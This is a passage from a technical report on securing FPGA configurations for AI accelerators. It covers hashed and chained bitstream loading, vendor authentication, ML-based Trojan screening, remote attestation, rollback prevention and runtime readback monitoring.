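If any step fails, the program resets the fabric and stops. The second round of hashing prevents the swap described above because the data sent to the port comes from on-chip memory and has just passed its own comparison. An 8 MB block has 147 pieces, so the stored list of 48-byte hashes takes about 7 KB. With the 56 KB buffer, the total is 63 KB, which matches the buffer size in Xilinx's *Zynq Ultrascale+ MPSoC Secure bitstream programming from Linux*. That guide also allows trusting external memory but recommends the on-chip method as more secure. The drawback of the on-chip method is that the processor has to read and hash everything twice.

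AMD's newer Versal chips avoid the second pass. AMD's *Versal Hashing Scheme* (2023) describes a chain in which each 32 KB chunk carries the hash of the next one. The owner builds the chain backwards. If $C_1, \dots, C_n$ are the chunks, $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ means that two pieces of data are joined together, then

$$h_n = H(C_n), \qquad h_i = H(C_i \,\|\, h_{i+1})$$

and the owner signs only $h_1$. The loader verifies that signature when the first chunk arrives. It then knows what the hash of the second chunk should be, which in turn gives it the hash of the third. Each chunk can go to the port as soon as it passes. An attacker can't reorder the chunks or mix those of two signed versions, because each hash fixes everything that comes after it. The extra hashes add only about 0.15% to the file.

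A whitelist could use the same chain without signatures, since $h_1$ identifies the whole file as an ordinary digest does. But $h_1$ depends on how the file is divided into chunks, so an operator who also wants periodic readback needs a second digest in each whitelist entry, computed over the frames alone.

The table compares the remedies for a 12 MB partial bitstream and a port that takes 3.2 Gbit/s.

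| Remedy | Protected memory | Added delay | Can unapproved frames get in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash the whole file first | 12 MB | About 30 ms | No |
| Keep the region disconnected | Almost none | Almost none | Yes, until the digest comparison |
| Check chained 32 KB chunks | 64 KB (one chunk loads as the next arrives) | About 0.1 ms, plus any signature check | No, but an approved circuit may be incomplete |

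The incomplete circuit in the last row can arise if chunk 200 fails after the first 199 have loaded, or if the host stops sending. Every loaded frame is then genuine, but the unfinished circuit behaves unpredictably. A chained check should therefore be combined with disconnection, which adds little overhead. After a failure, the loader should overwrite the region with a blank bitstream.

Chaudhuri, Nassar and colleagues (2024) showed in *Hacking the Fabric* that a bitstream that has passed a valid check can still be corrupted during loading and stay corrupted until the next load. The operator therefore also needs a check after loading.

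### What the vendors' own checks cover

Vendor authentication runs in fixed silicon or in firmware, where a bad partial bitstream can't overwrite it. The 2008 checker is part of the fabric and is loaded with the start-up bitstream, so it is only as trustworthy as that bitstream. But a builder can add it to a chip whose vendor doesn't authenticate partial bitstreams, such as AMD's plain FPGAs.

AMD's *Known Limitations* (2023) lists another restriction for UltraScale and UltraScale+: if the start-up bitstream uses RSA authentication, the chip supports only unencrypted partial bitstreams. So an owner who chooses the strongest protection at start-up gets no cryptographic protection from the vendor for later swaps. The 2008 approach works well here because the fuses authenticate the start-up bitstream, which contains the checker, and the checker authenticates every partial bitstream. For this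 to work, the builder also has to close the other routes into the configuration memory, such as JTAG and the PCI Express port, because data sent through them would bypass the checker.

AMD's *Design Revision Checks* suggests putting an identifier in front of each partial bitstream, so that the user's own controller can reject any file that doesn't belong with the current static region. This prevents someone from loading the wrong file by accident, but an attacker can copy the identifier onto another file.

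AMD's *FPGA Manager Solution* (2025) lists both authenticated and unauthenticated partial bitstreams among those that its Linux software can load on the Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC during operation. An operator therefore has to make sure that the system refuses the unauthenticated ones.

According to AMD's *Versal Authentication Support* (2025), the owner of a Versal chip can sign the boot image with RSA-4096 or elliptic-curve keys, using SHA-3 for the hashes. The image can also include a table of digests, one for each of its parts, which is close to a whitelist. The chip's firmware authenticates the table once and then only compares each part with its digest, which avoids repeated signature checks. AMD's *Checksum Verification* (2025) describes a simpler test, on by default in some of the newest Versal models, that compares the image with a SHA-3 digest stored inside it. Without a signature,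 this test protects only against accidental damage.

Intel (2023) describes a check on partial bitstreams for its Stratix 10 FPGAs. The owner first loads a signed bitstream for the whole chip. Each later partial bitstream must have a valid signature and match the currently loaded static region. The chip stops the load if the signature is missing, invalid or expired, and will accept a correctly signed file afterward. The matching requirement prevents someone from loading a genuine circuit built for a different version of the static wiring.

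Microchip doesn't allow unencrypted bitstreams. Its *Bitstream Encryption and Authentication* says that every bitstream carries a MAC based on SHA-256, and that a factory-defined key is used if the user hasn't set one. Under the factory key, a valid MAC isn't evidence that the chip's owner approved the circuit.

A vendor signature generally shows who approved a file, while a digest comparison shows that the file is one particular approved circuit. Suppose reviewers find a Trojan in version 2.2 of a matrix multiplier and withdraw it. The old file's signature remains valid unless the owner cancels the key, but the operator can block the file at the next load by deleting its digest from the whitelist. An operator whose chip supports signed partial bitstreams should therefore use both checks.

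### Screening a bitstream that has no listed digest

A cloud provider may receive circuits that nobody has reviewed, and it cannot tell from a digest or signature from the customer whether such a circuit contains a Trojan. Researchers at the University of South Carolina have tried to detect Trojans from the raw bytes of the bitstream, without source code, a netlist or the vendor's tools.

*Real-time ML-based Defense Against Malicious Payload in Reconfigurable Embedded Systems* (Stahle-Smith, 2025) presents the first version of a Trojan detector. It counts how often each byte value occurs in a bitstream, compresses the counts into fewer numbers and passes them to a random forest. The bitstreams came from AES-128 encryption circuits and RS232 serial-port circuits, with and without Trojans, and from empty designs. Some classes had few examples, so the training also used synthetic ones interpolated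 between the real ones.

The successor is BLADEI, which Stahle-Smith, Antley and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware-Accelerated Line-Rate Bitstream Screening for Secure FPGA Reconfiguration*, trained on a much larger collection. They took 23 designs from Trust-Hub, a public library of circuits with known Trojans, and compiled them with various placement and routing settings. BLADEI computes 278 statistics. The first 256 are the shares of each byte value:

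$$v_j = \frac{\text{number of bytes equal to } j}{\text{length of the file}}, \qquad j = 0, \dots, 255$$

The other statistics include the entropy (how evenly the values are spread), the variance, and how often one byte differs from the next. A neural network also looks for local patterns in a sample of 4,096 bytes, and a classifier combines the network's output with the statistics.

| | 2025 version | BLADEI |
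|---|---|---|
| Bitstreams | 122 | 1,383 |
| Designs | AES-128, RS232 and empty | 23 designs in seven families |
| Accuracy in cross-validation | 98% | 91% |
| False negatives | 2.86% | 7 of 134 malicious files (5.2%) |
| Time per file on a PYNQ-Z1 board | 3.35 s | 16.4 s |

BLADEI was given a harder test, so its lower accuracy doesn't mean it is a worse detector. The 2025 figures come from very few files. A false-negative rate of 2.86% is one in 35, so it may reflect a single miss. Stahle-Smith also claims "perfect classification", which can't be right if there were any misses. The reported false-positive rate was 0.8%.

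BLADEI's false-positive rate has to be estimated. The test set was a fifth of the collection, about 277 files, of which 134 were malicious. If the accuracy on these files was also 91%, there were about 25 errors, and 18 of them must have been false alarms among the 143 harmless files, a rate of roughly one in eight. At that rate, in a cloud where one submission in 1,000 contained a Trojan, fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct.

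It's also unclear how well BLADEI would do on an unfamiliar circuit. There are about 60 versions of each design, so a random split would put versions of the same design into both the training and the test files. A classifier could then score well by recognising particular designs. Leaving whole designs out of the training files would be a better test, and the power-attack scanner of Nassar and colleagues did badly on some attacks in that kind of test. The neural network doesn't seem to help much. A single decision tree also reached 91%, perhaps because the 4,096-byte sample is only about 0.1% of an average file. An attacker who knows the method could also adjust unused bits to make the statistics look ordinary. Stahle-Smith and colleagues leave resistance to such manipulation for future work.

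Speed is the other obstacle. Computing the statistics in software takes about 15 of the 16.4 seconds. Stahle-Smith and colleagues propose a circuit that would compute them as the file streams in, at one byte per clock cycle. At 100 MHz, an average file of 3.86 MB would take 38.6 ms in the ideal case, or about 46 ms by their more detailed estimate. They haven't built the complete system, and the classifier would still need about 1.4 seconds to classify the file. For now, screening has to happen before the load rather than during it.

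When there is nothing to compare a file with, a statistical verdict can still help a provider decide which submissions to review first, and it could flag a known Trojan that someone has recompiled to get a new digest. But a "harmless" verdict only means that the file resembles harmless examples, and in its test BLADEI gave that verdict to about one malicious file in twenty. A provider should therefore review a circuit before whitelisting it. It should also keep comparing digests for circuits already on the whitelist, because a small change to an approved circuit may barely alter the statistics but will change the digest. If the provider accepts a screened file, it should record the file's digest with the verdict so that the loader can confirm it has received the same file.

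## Reporting the loaded configuration to an outside verifier

The loader's checks protect whoever controls the accelerator. A customer who rents it, or an inspector who doubts its owner, needs evidence that doesn't rest on the owner's word. Attestation can provide it. *On the Verification of Control Flow Attestation Evidence* (2024) describes the usual exchange for processors. The verifier sends a challenge, the device measures its memory together with the challenge, and the verifier compares the result with the value it expects. Early versions used no secret and relied partly on the device's response time. Wireless network delays are too unpredictable for that, so later versions require a MAC or a signature.

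### The report and its fields

For an FPGA with $k$ reconfigurable regions, the device can send

$$R = n \,\|\, \mathit{id} \,\|\, v \,\|\, d_0 \,\|\, d_1 \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, d_k, \qquad \sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_{sk}(R)$$

Here $n$ is the verifier's nonce, $\mathit{id}$ is the chip's identity, $v$ is the edition of the whitelist that the loader enforces, $d_0$ is the digest of the static region, and $d_1$ to $d_k$ are the digests of the reconfigurable regions. The private key $sk$ stays on the chip. When $R$ and $\sigma$ arrive, the verifier does the following:

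1. Look up the public key registered for $\mathit{id}$ and check the signature.
2. Check that $n$ is the nonce it has just sent.
3. Check that $v$ is the newest edition of the whitelist.
4. Look up each digest in the whitelist entries for its region.

Using a separate digest for each region keeps the whitelist short. With four reconfigurable regions and twenty circuits approved for each, the verifier needs 80 entries, plus one for the static region. With a single digest of the whole chip, it would need an entry for every combination of circuits, or $20^4 = 160{,}000$.

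Each field blocks a particular attack.

| Omitted field | What a dishonest operator can do |
|---|---|
| Nonce | Record a clean report now and send it again next month |
| Identity | Let an approved accelerator answer for a modified one, if the two share a key |
| Whitelist edition | Restore last year's whitelist, then load a circuit that reviewers have since withdrawn |
| Digests | Run any circuit at all, because the reply only proves which chip answered and when |
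| Signature | Write the whole report in host software |

*Configurable hardware device* (2023), a US patent, criticises an earlier patent application for not using a nonce when comparing the digest of the loaded data with a reference. The nonce also has to be unpredictable. If an operator could guess future nonces, they could collect signed reports for them while the approved circuit is loaded, then submit those reports after loading a different one.

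Even a complete report only identifies the chip that signed it. An operator could keep one approved accelerator card to answer inspections while unregistered cards run the actual workloads. Drimer studied a related fraud with payment cards, in which someone relays messages between a card and a distant terminal. He built a circuit for distance bounding, where the verifier times the replies to very fast challenges, so a device too far away can't answer soon enough. This could show that the responding chip is in the right rack, but an inspector would still have to count the accelerator cards.

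### Preventing a return to an old version

A verifier who has deleted a withdrawn circuit from the whitelist will notice in the next report if a device has loaded that circuit. By then the circuit may have run for hours, so the device should refuse to load it.

Devic, Torres and Badrignans, in *Remote bitstream update protocol preventing replay attacks*, compare several ways to check which bitstream version an FPGA has loaded. The simplest needs no memory on the chip. A server regularly sends a nonce, and the FPGA returns the nonce and its version number, encrypted under a key unique to the device. This works on any FPGA, but it only detects an old version, and the server has to keep asking. A second option puts a version check in the chip's fixed configuration logic, which only the manufacturer can do. Devic and colleagues estimate that this logic would take about 24,000 gates, compared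 with 23,000 for encryption and authentication alone.

Devic and colleagues built a different design on an Actel Fusion, an FPGA with on-chip flash memory. The server first sends an encrypted update command with the version number it expects the device to have. If this matches the number in flash, the device adds one to its number and acknowledges the command. The server then sends the bitstream with the new version number, which the device checks before acknowledging again. A recorded copy of an old bitstream has a version number that is now too low, so the device rejects it. The same bitstream works on every device. Devic and colleagues found that the protection added no significant time.

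Most FPGAs used as accelerators have volatile configuration memory and no flash on the chip. External flash is a poor substitute because an operator with physical access can copy its contents and restore them later. One-time fuses can't be reset, but each new version uses up at least one fuse.

### Reports of what the chip loaded

Altera's FPGAs have a built-in controller, the Secure Device Manager, that configures the fabric. Intel's *Security Overview for SDM-Based FPGA Devices* (2025) explains that the manager gives an outside verifier certificates of its identity and signed measurements of the configured bitstream. The verifier compares the certificates with known ones and the measurements with reference values from Quartus, the vendor's design software. A builder doesn't have to put any attestation logic in the fabric, and a bad circuit can't rewrite the manager.

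Intel's wording suggests that the manager measures the bitstream while loading it. If so, the report would stay the same even if radiation or a debugging tool later changed the circuit by altering a frame.

The loaded circuits can also change between reports. If a device reports its circuits but doesn't block any, an operator could load an unapproved circuit just after an inspection, copy some weights, and restore the approved circuit before the next challenge. A 12 MB region takes about 30 ms to load, so all of this could take less than a second. *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (2020) addresses this gap between checking and use for small processors. Its design, RATA, records when the attested memory last changed and includes that time in the result. One version needs 128 bits of storage, half for a clock and half for the time of the last change, and another needs 512 bits.

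An FPGA loader could keep a similar record of loads. After loading circuit $d_t$ into region $r_t$, it would update a running digest:

$$L_t = H(L_{t-1} \,\|\, r_t \,\|\, d_t)$$

The signed report would include $L_t$, and the operator would send the full list of loads separately. The verifier would recompute $L_t$ from the list, and a missing or altered entry would give a different result. The loader also needs to count restarts in nonvolatile memory, or the operator could erase the history by switching the card off. The log can't record changes that bypass the loader, such as those made through JTAG.

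### Reports of what the memory holds now

In a different approach, the device reads its configuration memory when the challenge arrives. *SACHa*, a 2019 paper by Vliegen, Rabbani and colleagues, proposed a circuit in the fabric that attests the whole FPGA, including itself, without a tamper-resistant module. *Configurable hardware device* describes in detail what appears to be the same scheme.

The static region contains an Ethernet connection, the internal configuration port and a circuit that computes a MAC. The exchange goes as follows:

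1. The verifier sends enough configuration data to overwrite all of the configuration memory outside the static region, including frames that the application doesn't use.
2. The verifier also writes the nonce into a register in a small region of its own, so that it can send a new nonce later without reloading the application.
3. The device reads back the entire configuration memory, static region included, and computes a MAC over it.
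4. The verifier computes the same MAC from its own copy and compares the two.

A compromised static region could try to return the right MAC while an unapproved application is running. It would have to feed the approved frames to the MAC circuit, so it would need to keep a copy of them. But the verifier's data has just filled the configuration memory, and the patent assumes that the fabric has too little other memory to hold that data and that the boot flash is only big enough for the static region. Under these assumptions, the approved frames can only be in the configuration memory, so the chip must be running the approved application.

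These assumptions are doubtful for an AI accelerator. A region covering half of the VU9P has 40 MB of configuration data, while the chip has about 43 MB of other memory. An attacker who alters only 100 frames would need to save the 100 originals, about 37 KB. Accelerator cards normally have external memory for the weights, which could hold many complete bitstreams. The verifier could fill that memory with random data and include it in the MAC, but this would take longer and interrupt any work in progress. It is probably better for the chip to authenticate the static region at start-up and then use a SACHa-style report to detect later changes.

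The MAC key is another weak point. The patent's example keeps it in a register in the static region, where anyone who can read the boot flash may find it. The patent instead recommends a physically unclonable function (PUF), a circuit that derives a key from tiny manufacturing differences between chips, so a copy of the circuit on another chip produces a different key. However, an altered static region on the same chip could presumably include the same PUF and read its output, so the start-up must still be trustworthy.

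The duration of the exchange depends on the network as well as the chip. The patent's example has a gigabit connection and a 100 MHz configuration port. Sending a full VU9P configuration over that connection would take at least 0.64 seconds, and reading it back through a 32-bit port would take another 0.2 seconds. If the verifier waited for a reply after each of the 215,460 frames, a round trip of only 0.2 ms would add 43 seconds. *Run-time Self Attestation of FPGA Based IoT Devices* gives SACHa's area overhead as 8.9% of the logic blocks and 9.6% of the memory blocks, but does not name the chip.

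Usama and colleagues propose testing the circuit's behaviour instead of hashing its configuration. The verifier chooses a starting state and a series of inputs, and a small module in the static region reports the resulting states, control signals and timing. For a tiny neural network on a ZedBoard, the module needed 124 lookup tables, compared with 2,169 for the network. Excluding communication time, a challenge of $L$ steps takes $0.04 + 0.03L$ µs, or about 30 µs for 1,000 steps.

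A harmless rebuild of the circuit would pass this test even though its digest had changed. The method detected all five kinds of modification that Usama and colleagues simulated, such as an extra state or a changed control signal. But it can find a Trojan only if the chosen inputs reveal its effects. A multiplier whose Trojan is triggered only by one particular 64-bit value would almost certainly pass. Usama and colleagues leave for future work Trojans that steal data without disturbing the circuit's operation, so the method isn't a substitute for a digest when the weights are confidential.

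### Withholding the key until the report passes

A verifier that holds the key to an encrypted bitstream can also withhold the key until the device passes the check, so a failed check prevents the circuit from running.

Papalamprou, Fotos and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Quantum and Blockchain-Based Attestation for Trusted FPGAs in B5G Networks*, use this method for FPGAs in mobile networks. They replace elliptic-curve signatures and key exchange because a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break them and let an attacker forge reports. In their system one company supplies the bitstream, another runs the servers with FPGAs, and the mobile network operator is usually the verifier. The protocol has five phases:

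1. The application provider encrypts the bitstream and sends it to the server.
2. The verifier sends a nonce $N_1$. The server returns a signed report $A_1 = N_1 \,\|\, C_1 \,\|\, C_2$, where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are SHA3-512 digests of the software and hardware that perform the attestation.
3. The verifier sends a new nonce $N_2$. The server hashes the encrypted bitstream to get $C_3$, encrypts $N_2 \,\|\, C_3$ with a key installed in the FPGA, and signs the result.
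4. If both reports are correct, the verifier sends the bitstream's decryption key under post-quantum encryption, and the server decrypts the bitstream and programs the FPGA.
5. The verifier records the result on a blockchain, whether or not the device passed.

The test application was an AI analytics accelerator. The best post-quantum combination, Dilithium for signatures and Kyber for key exchange, took about 2% longer than the elliptic-curve version on both an Alveo U280 card and a smaller ZCU104 board. The percentage is low partly because other steps are slow. Configuring the Alveo with the encryption circuit took about 3.8 seconds, and 2% of that step alone is 76 ms. The encryption circuit and its connection to the processor used 9% of the Alveo's lookup tables and 12% of its memory blocks.

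The report covers the encrypted file just before loading, so it can't show whether the configuration has changed since. A more serious problem is that the operator generates the signing keys and supplies the reference digests for the attestation software and hardware. An operator who kept a copy of the private key could sign the expected digests without running the approved software, although Papalamprou and colleagues claim that phase 2 guarantees the server's integrity even if its operator is malicious. They suggest that a PUF could generate keys securely, which would help if the private signing key never left the chip. The blockchain makes past results hard to alter, including any forged pass.

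### Reports before and after execution

In Armanuzzaman and Zhao (2022), in *BYOTEE*, the report covers a particular program and its data as well as the circuit. BYOTEE builds enclaves in the fabric, each with its own processor, memory and connections. As the chip starts, its boot software computes a chain of digests:

$$m_1 = H(\text{first boot loader}), \quad m_2 = H(m_1 \,\|\, \text{second boot loader}), \quad m_3 = H(m_2 \,\|\, \text{bitstream} \,\|\, \text{firmware})$$

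A change to any of these components changes $m_3$. Before a program runs, the enclave's firmware measures the program, its input, the verifier's nonce, the firmware itself and $m_3$. After the run, the firmware measures them again, except for data the program may legitimately change, and includes the output and the earlier measurement in the new one. A verifier can then link a result to the circuit, program and input that supposedly produced it, which it couldn't do with a report on the configuration alone.

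Measuring three small programs took between 31 and 261 ms each, or about 125 ms per 10,000 bytes. Hashing is slow because it runs on a 100 MHz processor built in the fabric. At the same rate, a 12 MB partial bitstream would take two and a half minutes, compared with about 30 ms for a dedicated SHA-3 circuit, so software hashing is suitable only for small programs.

BYOTEE is meant to withstand a compromised operating system, but the boot software leaves $m_3$ in memory that the operating system can write to. An attacker could replace $m_3$ with the value for an approved bitstream unless the firmware copies it first. Armanuzzaman and Zhao also accept that malicious input could take over an enclave's firmware, after which the firmware's measurements could not be trusted.

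### Rented FPGAs

A cloud customer wants to send data to an accelerator that neither the cloud provider nor other tenants can read. *ShEF* (2021) involves the customer, the company that designed the accelerator, and a small trusted program on the FPGA called the Security Kernel. The kernel has its own attestation key pair, and the chip's permanent device key vouches for both the kernel and the public half of the pair:

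$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_{\text{device}}\big(H(\text{kernel}) \,\|\, pk_{\text{attest}}\big)$$

The designer checks the signature and the kernel's hash, then releases the bitstream key to the kernel. The kernel decrypts the bitstream in on-chip memory and loads it. The customer receives a temporary key for encrypting data. The signature must cover $pk_{\text{attest}}$ because, if it covered only the kernel's hash, the host could forward a genuine signature with its own public key, and the designer would send the bitstream key to the host.

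In ShEF, the designer does the checking, so customers have to trust the designer's verdict. Customers can choose their designer, but an inspector who suspects the designer and the owner of cooperating would have to check the chip's signature and the bitstream independently.

*TNIC* (2025) uses a similar chain for an FPGA network card in an untrusted cloud. The manufacturer burns a secret key into each card, and the firmware uses it to sign a controller program's measurement and public key. The controller then answers a nonce from the circuit supplier. TNIC's manufacturer, system designer and circuit supplier all trust each other. In *Towards Runtime Customizable Trusted Execution Environment on FPGA-SoC* (2023), a trusted third party checks each component's measurements during start-up and certifies a device key derived from a PUF. The customer then agrees a session key with the device and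 uses it to encrypt the bitstream and the data.

### Who holds the keys and reference digests

These systems place trust in different parties, as the table shows.

| System | Key behind the report | Source of the expected values |
|---|---|---|
| Altera's Secure Device Manager | Device identity with a certificate | Quartus, from the bitstream |
| SACHa | MAC key shared with the verifier | The verifier's copy of the configuration |
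| Papalamprou and colleagues | Signing key generated by the server's operator | The operator and the application provider |
| BYOTEE | Device, developer or shared key | The developers' approved files |
| ShEF | Device key that certifies an attestation key | The accelerator's designer |

When an inspector is checking the owner, the private key should come from inside the chip or from the manufacturer, and the owner should never be able to read it. The inspector then has to trust the manufacturer. Coughlin, Cusack and colleagues (2019) showed on a Zynq UltraScale+ that the root of trust for attestation doesn't have to be fixed, whereas in Intel SGX it is always Intel. An inspector and an owner could therefore agree on another party as the root of trust, though they would still depend on the chip's manufacturer.

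A signature is also better than a MAC if the result might be disputed. The inspector holds the MAC key, so an owner accused based on a SACHa report could claim that the inspector forged it. The inspector could show a signed report to a third party but could not have forged it.

The expected digests need as much care as the keys. If the owner compiles the design in Quartus and sends the inspector the resulting digests, a match proves only that the chip holds whatever the owner built. The inspector should get the expected digests from an independent rebuild or from an auditor who signs the approved ones.

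A verifier can check a digest without seeing the design, but it can still tell when the same circuit appears on another chip or is loaded again later. A verifier with a copy of a competitor's bitstream could also hash it to find out who uses it. SACHa reveals much more because the verifier needs the complete configuration to compute the MAC, so it is best suited to cases where the designer is the verifier. In the system of Papalamprou and colleagues, the verifier handles the decryption key and could read the design if it also obtained the encrypted file.

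An owner who wants to keep a design secret from an inspector could let an auditor both accept review the source and sign its digest. The inspector would then compare the chip's report with the signed digest, but would have to trust the auditor not to miss or conceal a Trojan.

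## Hashing the configuration again while the accelerator runs

Load-time checks and attestation reports describe the configuration at one moment, but radiation or someone with access to the JTAG connector can alter it afterwards. *Methods for Securing the Integrity of FPGA Configurations* (Webb, 2006) cites experiments in which a photographic flash lamp and a laser pointer altered single memory cells on chips whose packaging had been opened.

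A monitor in the static region can catch such changes by repeatedly reading back and hashing the configuration while the accelerator runs. SACHa also reads the configuration back, but only when an outside verifier requests it. *Resilient and Secure Programmable System-on-Chip Accelerator Offload* (2024) describes a protocol for handing work to accelerators and mentions this kind of readback as an additional way to detect tampering.

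### One pass of the check

The monitor repeats the following steps:

1. Choose a block of frames, such as the first 20 in a region.
2. Read them through the internal configuration port.
3. Set every bit that changes in normal use to zero.
4. Hash the result.
5. Compare the digest with the stored reference for that block.
6. If they match, go on to the next block. If they differ, raise an alarm, disconnect the region, and either reload the block or stop.

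The loader's digest can't be the reference because it covers the frames as they appear in the file, before step 3. A whitelist entry therefore needs a second set of digests, with one digest per block. After an authorised swap, the monitor has to switch to the new circuit's set, or it will report the new circuit as an attack.

### Bits that change in normal use

Readback returns the current contents of the flip-flops along with the settings of the lookup tables and wires. A counter in a matrix multiplier changes on every tick, so two readings of the same unaltered circuit would almost always have different digests. The solution is a mask $M$, which has a 0 for every bit that may change and a 1 for every other bit. For a frame $F$, the monitor computes

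$$d = H(F \land M)$$

where $\land$ combines the two bit by bit and gives 1 only if both bits are 1. Suppose an eight-bit frame reads 10110110 and the fourth bit belongs to a flip-flop. With the mask 11101111, the monitor hashes 10100110. If the flip-flop changes to 0, the frame reads 10100110 and the monitor hashes the same value as before.

Flip-flops have fixed positions, so one mask for them works for every circuit on a given chip model. Block memories hold weights and intermediate results. A designer can also use lookup tables as small memories, and the contents of those tables change during operation. The tables to mask vary by circuit, so each circuit's whitelist entry should include this part of the mask. The approvers' signatures should cover it too, because an attacker who could add zeros to the mask could hide any change.

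An attacker can alter masked bits without changing the digest. If the designer stores the upper limit of a region's permitted addresses in flip-flops, flipping one of them could give the region access to another customer's memory, and readback would not reveal it. The digest would cover a limit built into lookup tables, but changing that limit would require a reconfiguration. Attackers can also exploit the contents of block memory, and *Interdiction in Practice* (2019) describes such an attack on the FPGA in a high-security USB drive. The monitor could hash weights separately through the memory's ordinary port, since they should stay constant during a job, but it has no reference for checking intermediate results.

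### Webb's system on a Virtex-4

Webb built a complete monitor on a Virtex-4 LX25, the second-smallest chip in its Xilinx range. The monitor has three parts that share one hash circuit: a checker for the running configuration, an authenticator for incoming partial bitstreams, and a challenge-response circuit for an outside verifier.

#### Reading and masking

The readback controller sends the internal port a starting address and a number of frames, switches it to reading, and collects the data byte by byte. Xilinx's design tools can produce a mask file, but for this chip it would take about 7.9 million bits, six times the capacity of the block memories. Even a list of the chip's 21,504 flip-flops would have taken too much space, so Webb looked for a pattern in their positions. He made a test design that used every flip-flop in one column and located them using a file from the design tools.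 The frames for the chip's logic come in blocks of 22, and the twenty-first frame of each block holds 128 flip-flop bits at regular intervals. A small circuit can therefore compute the mask as the data arrives.

The readings still varied after Webb masked the flip-flops. He solved this by skipping the first and last frames of each block, without identifying what was changing in them.

| Frames on the chip | Number | Share |
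|---|---|---|
| Hashed | 3,360 | 55.8% |
| Skipped in the logic section | 336 | 5.6% |
| Skipped elsewhere (pins, clocks, block memories and their wiring) | 2,326 | 38.6% |

The checker thus ignores 44% of the frames, more than masking requires. The pin settings and the wiring around the block memories don't normally change during operation, so a more thorough monitor should check them too.

#### Hashing and the choice of block size

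The hash controller hashes the 20 remaining frames of each block (3,280 bytes) into one 128-bit MD5 digest. If a digest differs from its reference, the comparator raises a flag and reports the block number.

Smaller blocks make repairs faster but need more digests. With one digest per frame, the system would only have to rewrite the altered frame, but the digests would take 430 kbit of storage. A single 128-bit digest would mean reloading the whole section after any alteration. Webb's 168 blocks need 21.504 kbit of digests, and reconfiguring one block takes 401 microseconds. A full scan takes 16.77 ms, so the repair adds little to the time an alteration can last.

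The references come from the first scan after start-up, which Webb assumes is safe. If the circuit already contains a Trojan, the Trojan becomes part of the reference. Webb suggests computing the references off the chip in future, and an operator with a whitelist should compute them from the approved file.

#### Authenticated repair and challenges

Webb intended an alarm to prompt an outside system to send a partial bitstream that repairs the block. He didn't build that outside system, but he did build the circuit that authenticates what it sends. Let $d_1, \dots, d_{168}$ be the trusted digests and $B$ the repair bitstream. The sender computes

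$$K = H(d_1 \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, d_{168}), \qquad t = H(K \,\|\, B)$$

and sends $t$ with $B$. The chip repeats the calculation and loads $B$ only if the results match.

For a challenge $c$, the chip replies with $H(c \,\|\, K')$, where $K'$ is the same kind of key as $K$, computed from the latest scan. If any block has changed, $K'$ differs from $K$ and the verifier receives the wrong answer. The chip replies at most once per scan, so if an attacker sends a query, the chip doesn't answer the verifier's query, which reveals that something is wrong.

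A builder today should change both formulas. The key $K$ depends only on the configuration, so anyone who obtains the start-up bitstream can compute it, and encrypting that bitstream isn't an option because Webb's chip can't combine encryption with readback. Mixing an independent secret key with the latest scan digests in the challenge reply would fix this. If the formula for $t$ uses MD5 or SHA-256, someone who has seen one valid pair of $B$ and $t$ can also append data to $B$ and compute a valid tag for the longer file without knowing $K$. The standard HMAC construction, which hashes twice, prevents this.

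Repairs can also leak the design. Webb points out that an attacker could damage one block after another and record each repair bitstream until they had the whole configuration. Keeping an encrypted copy on the board, or encrypting the repair files, would make this harder.

#### Tests and costs

Webb tested the system with a small circuit that checks whether numbers of the form $2^n - 1$ are prime and turns on one of two lights. He simulated fault attacks by loading altered frames.

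| Alteration | Frames changed | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the wires to the two lights | 24, in four blocks | Yes, in all four |
| Invert both output signals | 2, in two blocks | Yes, in both |
| Change the contents of one lookup table | 1 | Yes |

The authenticator also rejected a modified partial bitstream, and the chip gave wrong replies to challenges after each kind of alteration. These tests confirm that the system works as designed, but Webb didn't try a real laser or flash lamp. Every alteration also stayed in place until the next scan, so the tests don't measure how well the checker catches brief changes.

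The system uses 7,509 of the chip's 10,752 slices (small groups of lookup tables and flip-flops), or 69%, which leaves little room for an accelerator. The same circuit would take up 28% of the mid-sized LX60 and 8% of the LX200, the largest chip in the range. The checker accounts for 70% of the system's area and MD5 for 16%.

At 50 MHz, hashing all the blocks takes 13.46 ms and skipping the unwanted frames takes another 3.31 ms, for a total of 16.77 ms. MD5 limits the clock speed. With a simple exclusive-or in its place, the system could run at 122 MHz and scan the chip in 6.87 ms.

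MD5 is also no longer secure enough, because a supplier who writes both a harmless and a malicious version of a block could give them the same digest. Webb mentions a machine costing over $10 million that could find two inputs with the same MD5 digest in 24 days, and an ordinary laptop can now do it in seconds. An attacker with a laser would have to match the digest of an existing block, which is still impractical. SHA-256 would prevent the supplier's attack but double the storage to 43 kbit.

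An attacker could also target the checker. Webb describes an attack that freezes it but leaves the correct digests in memory, so the chip keeps answering challenges correctly. He thinks this would take detailed knowledge of the design and several precise faults within one 20-nanosecond clock tick. The stored digests are an easier target because they are in block memory, which the checker doesn't scan.

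### How long a scan takes on a larger chip

Suppose a monitor has to scan 30 MB of configuration data, about 80,600 frames on an UltraScale+ chip. The internal port delivers 400 MB/s, so reading takes

$$\frac{30}{400} = 0.075 \text{ seconds}$$

or 75 ms. Hashing is slower. CAST, a company that sells ready-made circuit designs, offers a SHA-256 core that needs 65 clock ticks for each 64-byte block and about 1,200 lookup tables. At 200 MHz, one such core processes

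$$\frac{64 \times 200 \times 10^6}{65} \approx 197 \text{ MB/s}$$

and needs about 152 ms for 30 MB. The port would be idle for half that time.

A second core would cut the scan to about 76 ms. Two cores can't share the work on a single digest, so each would hash different blocks of frames. The SHA-3 core from the loading check would also keep up with the port.

Digest storage matters more at this size. With 20 frames per block, the monitor needs about 4,000 SHA-256 digests, or 129 KB. With 200 frames per block, it needs only 13 KB, but each repair must reload 74 KB of data. That takes less than 0.2 ms at the port's full speed, so larger blocks are probably better here.

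### The chance of catching a brief alteration

If a scan takes time $T$ and an attacker alters one frame for a time $L$, the chance that the monitor reads the frame during the alteration is

$$P = \min\left(1, \frac{L}{T}\right)$$

A 75 ms scan has a 15/75, or 0.2, chance of catching an alteration that lasts 15 ms. With a single SHA-256 core, the scan takes 152 ms and the chance falls to about 0.1. If the attacker leaves the alteration in place, the 75 ms scan reaches it after 37.5 ms on average and 75 ms at most, plus the short time needed to finish hashing the block.

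The calculation assumes that:

- the monitor scans without pauses and reads every frame once per scan, in the same order;
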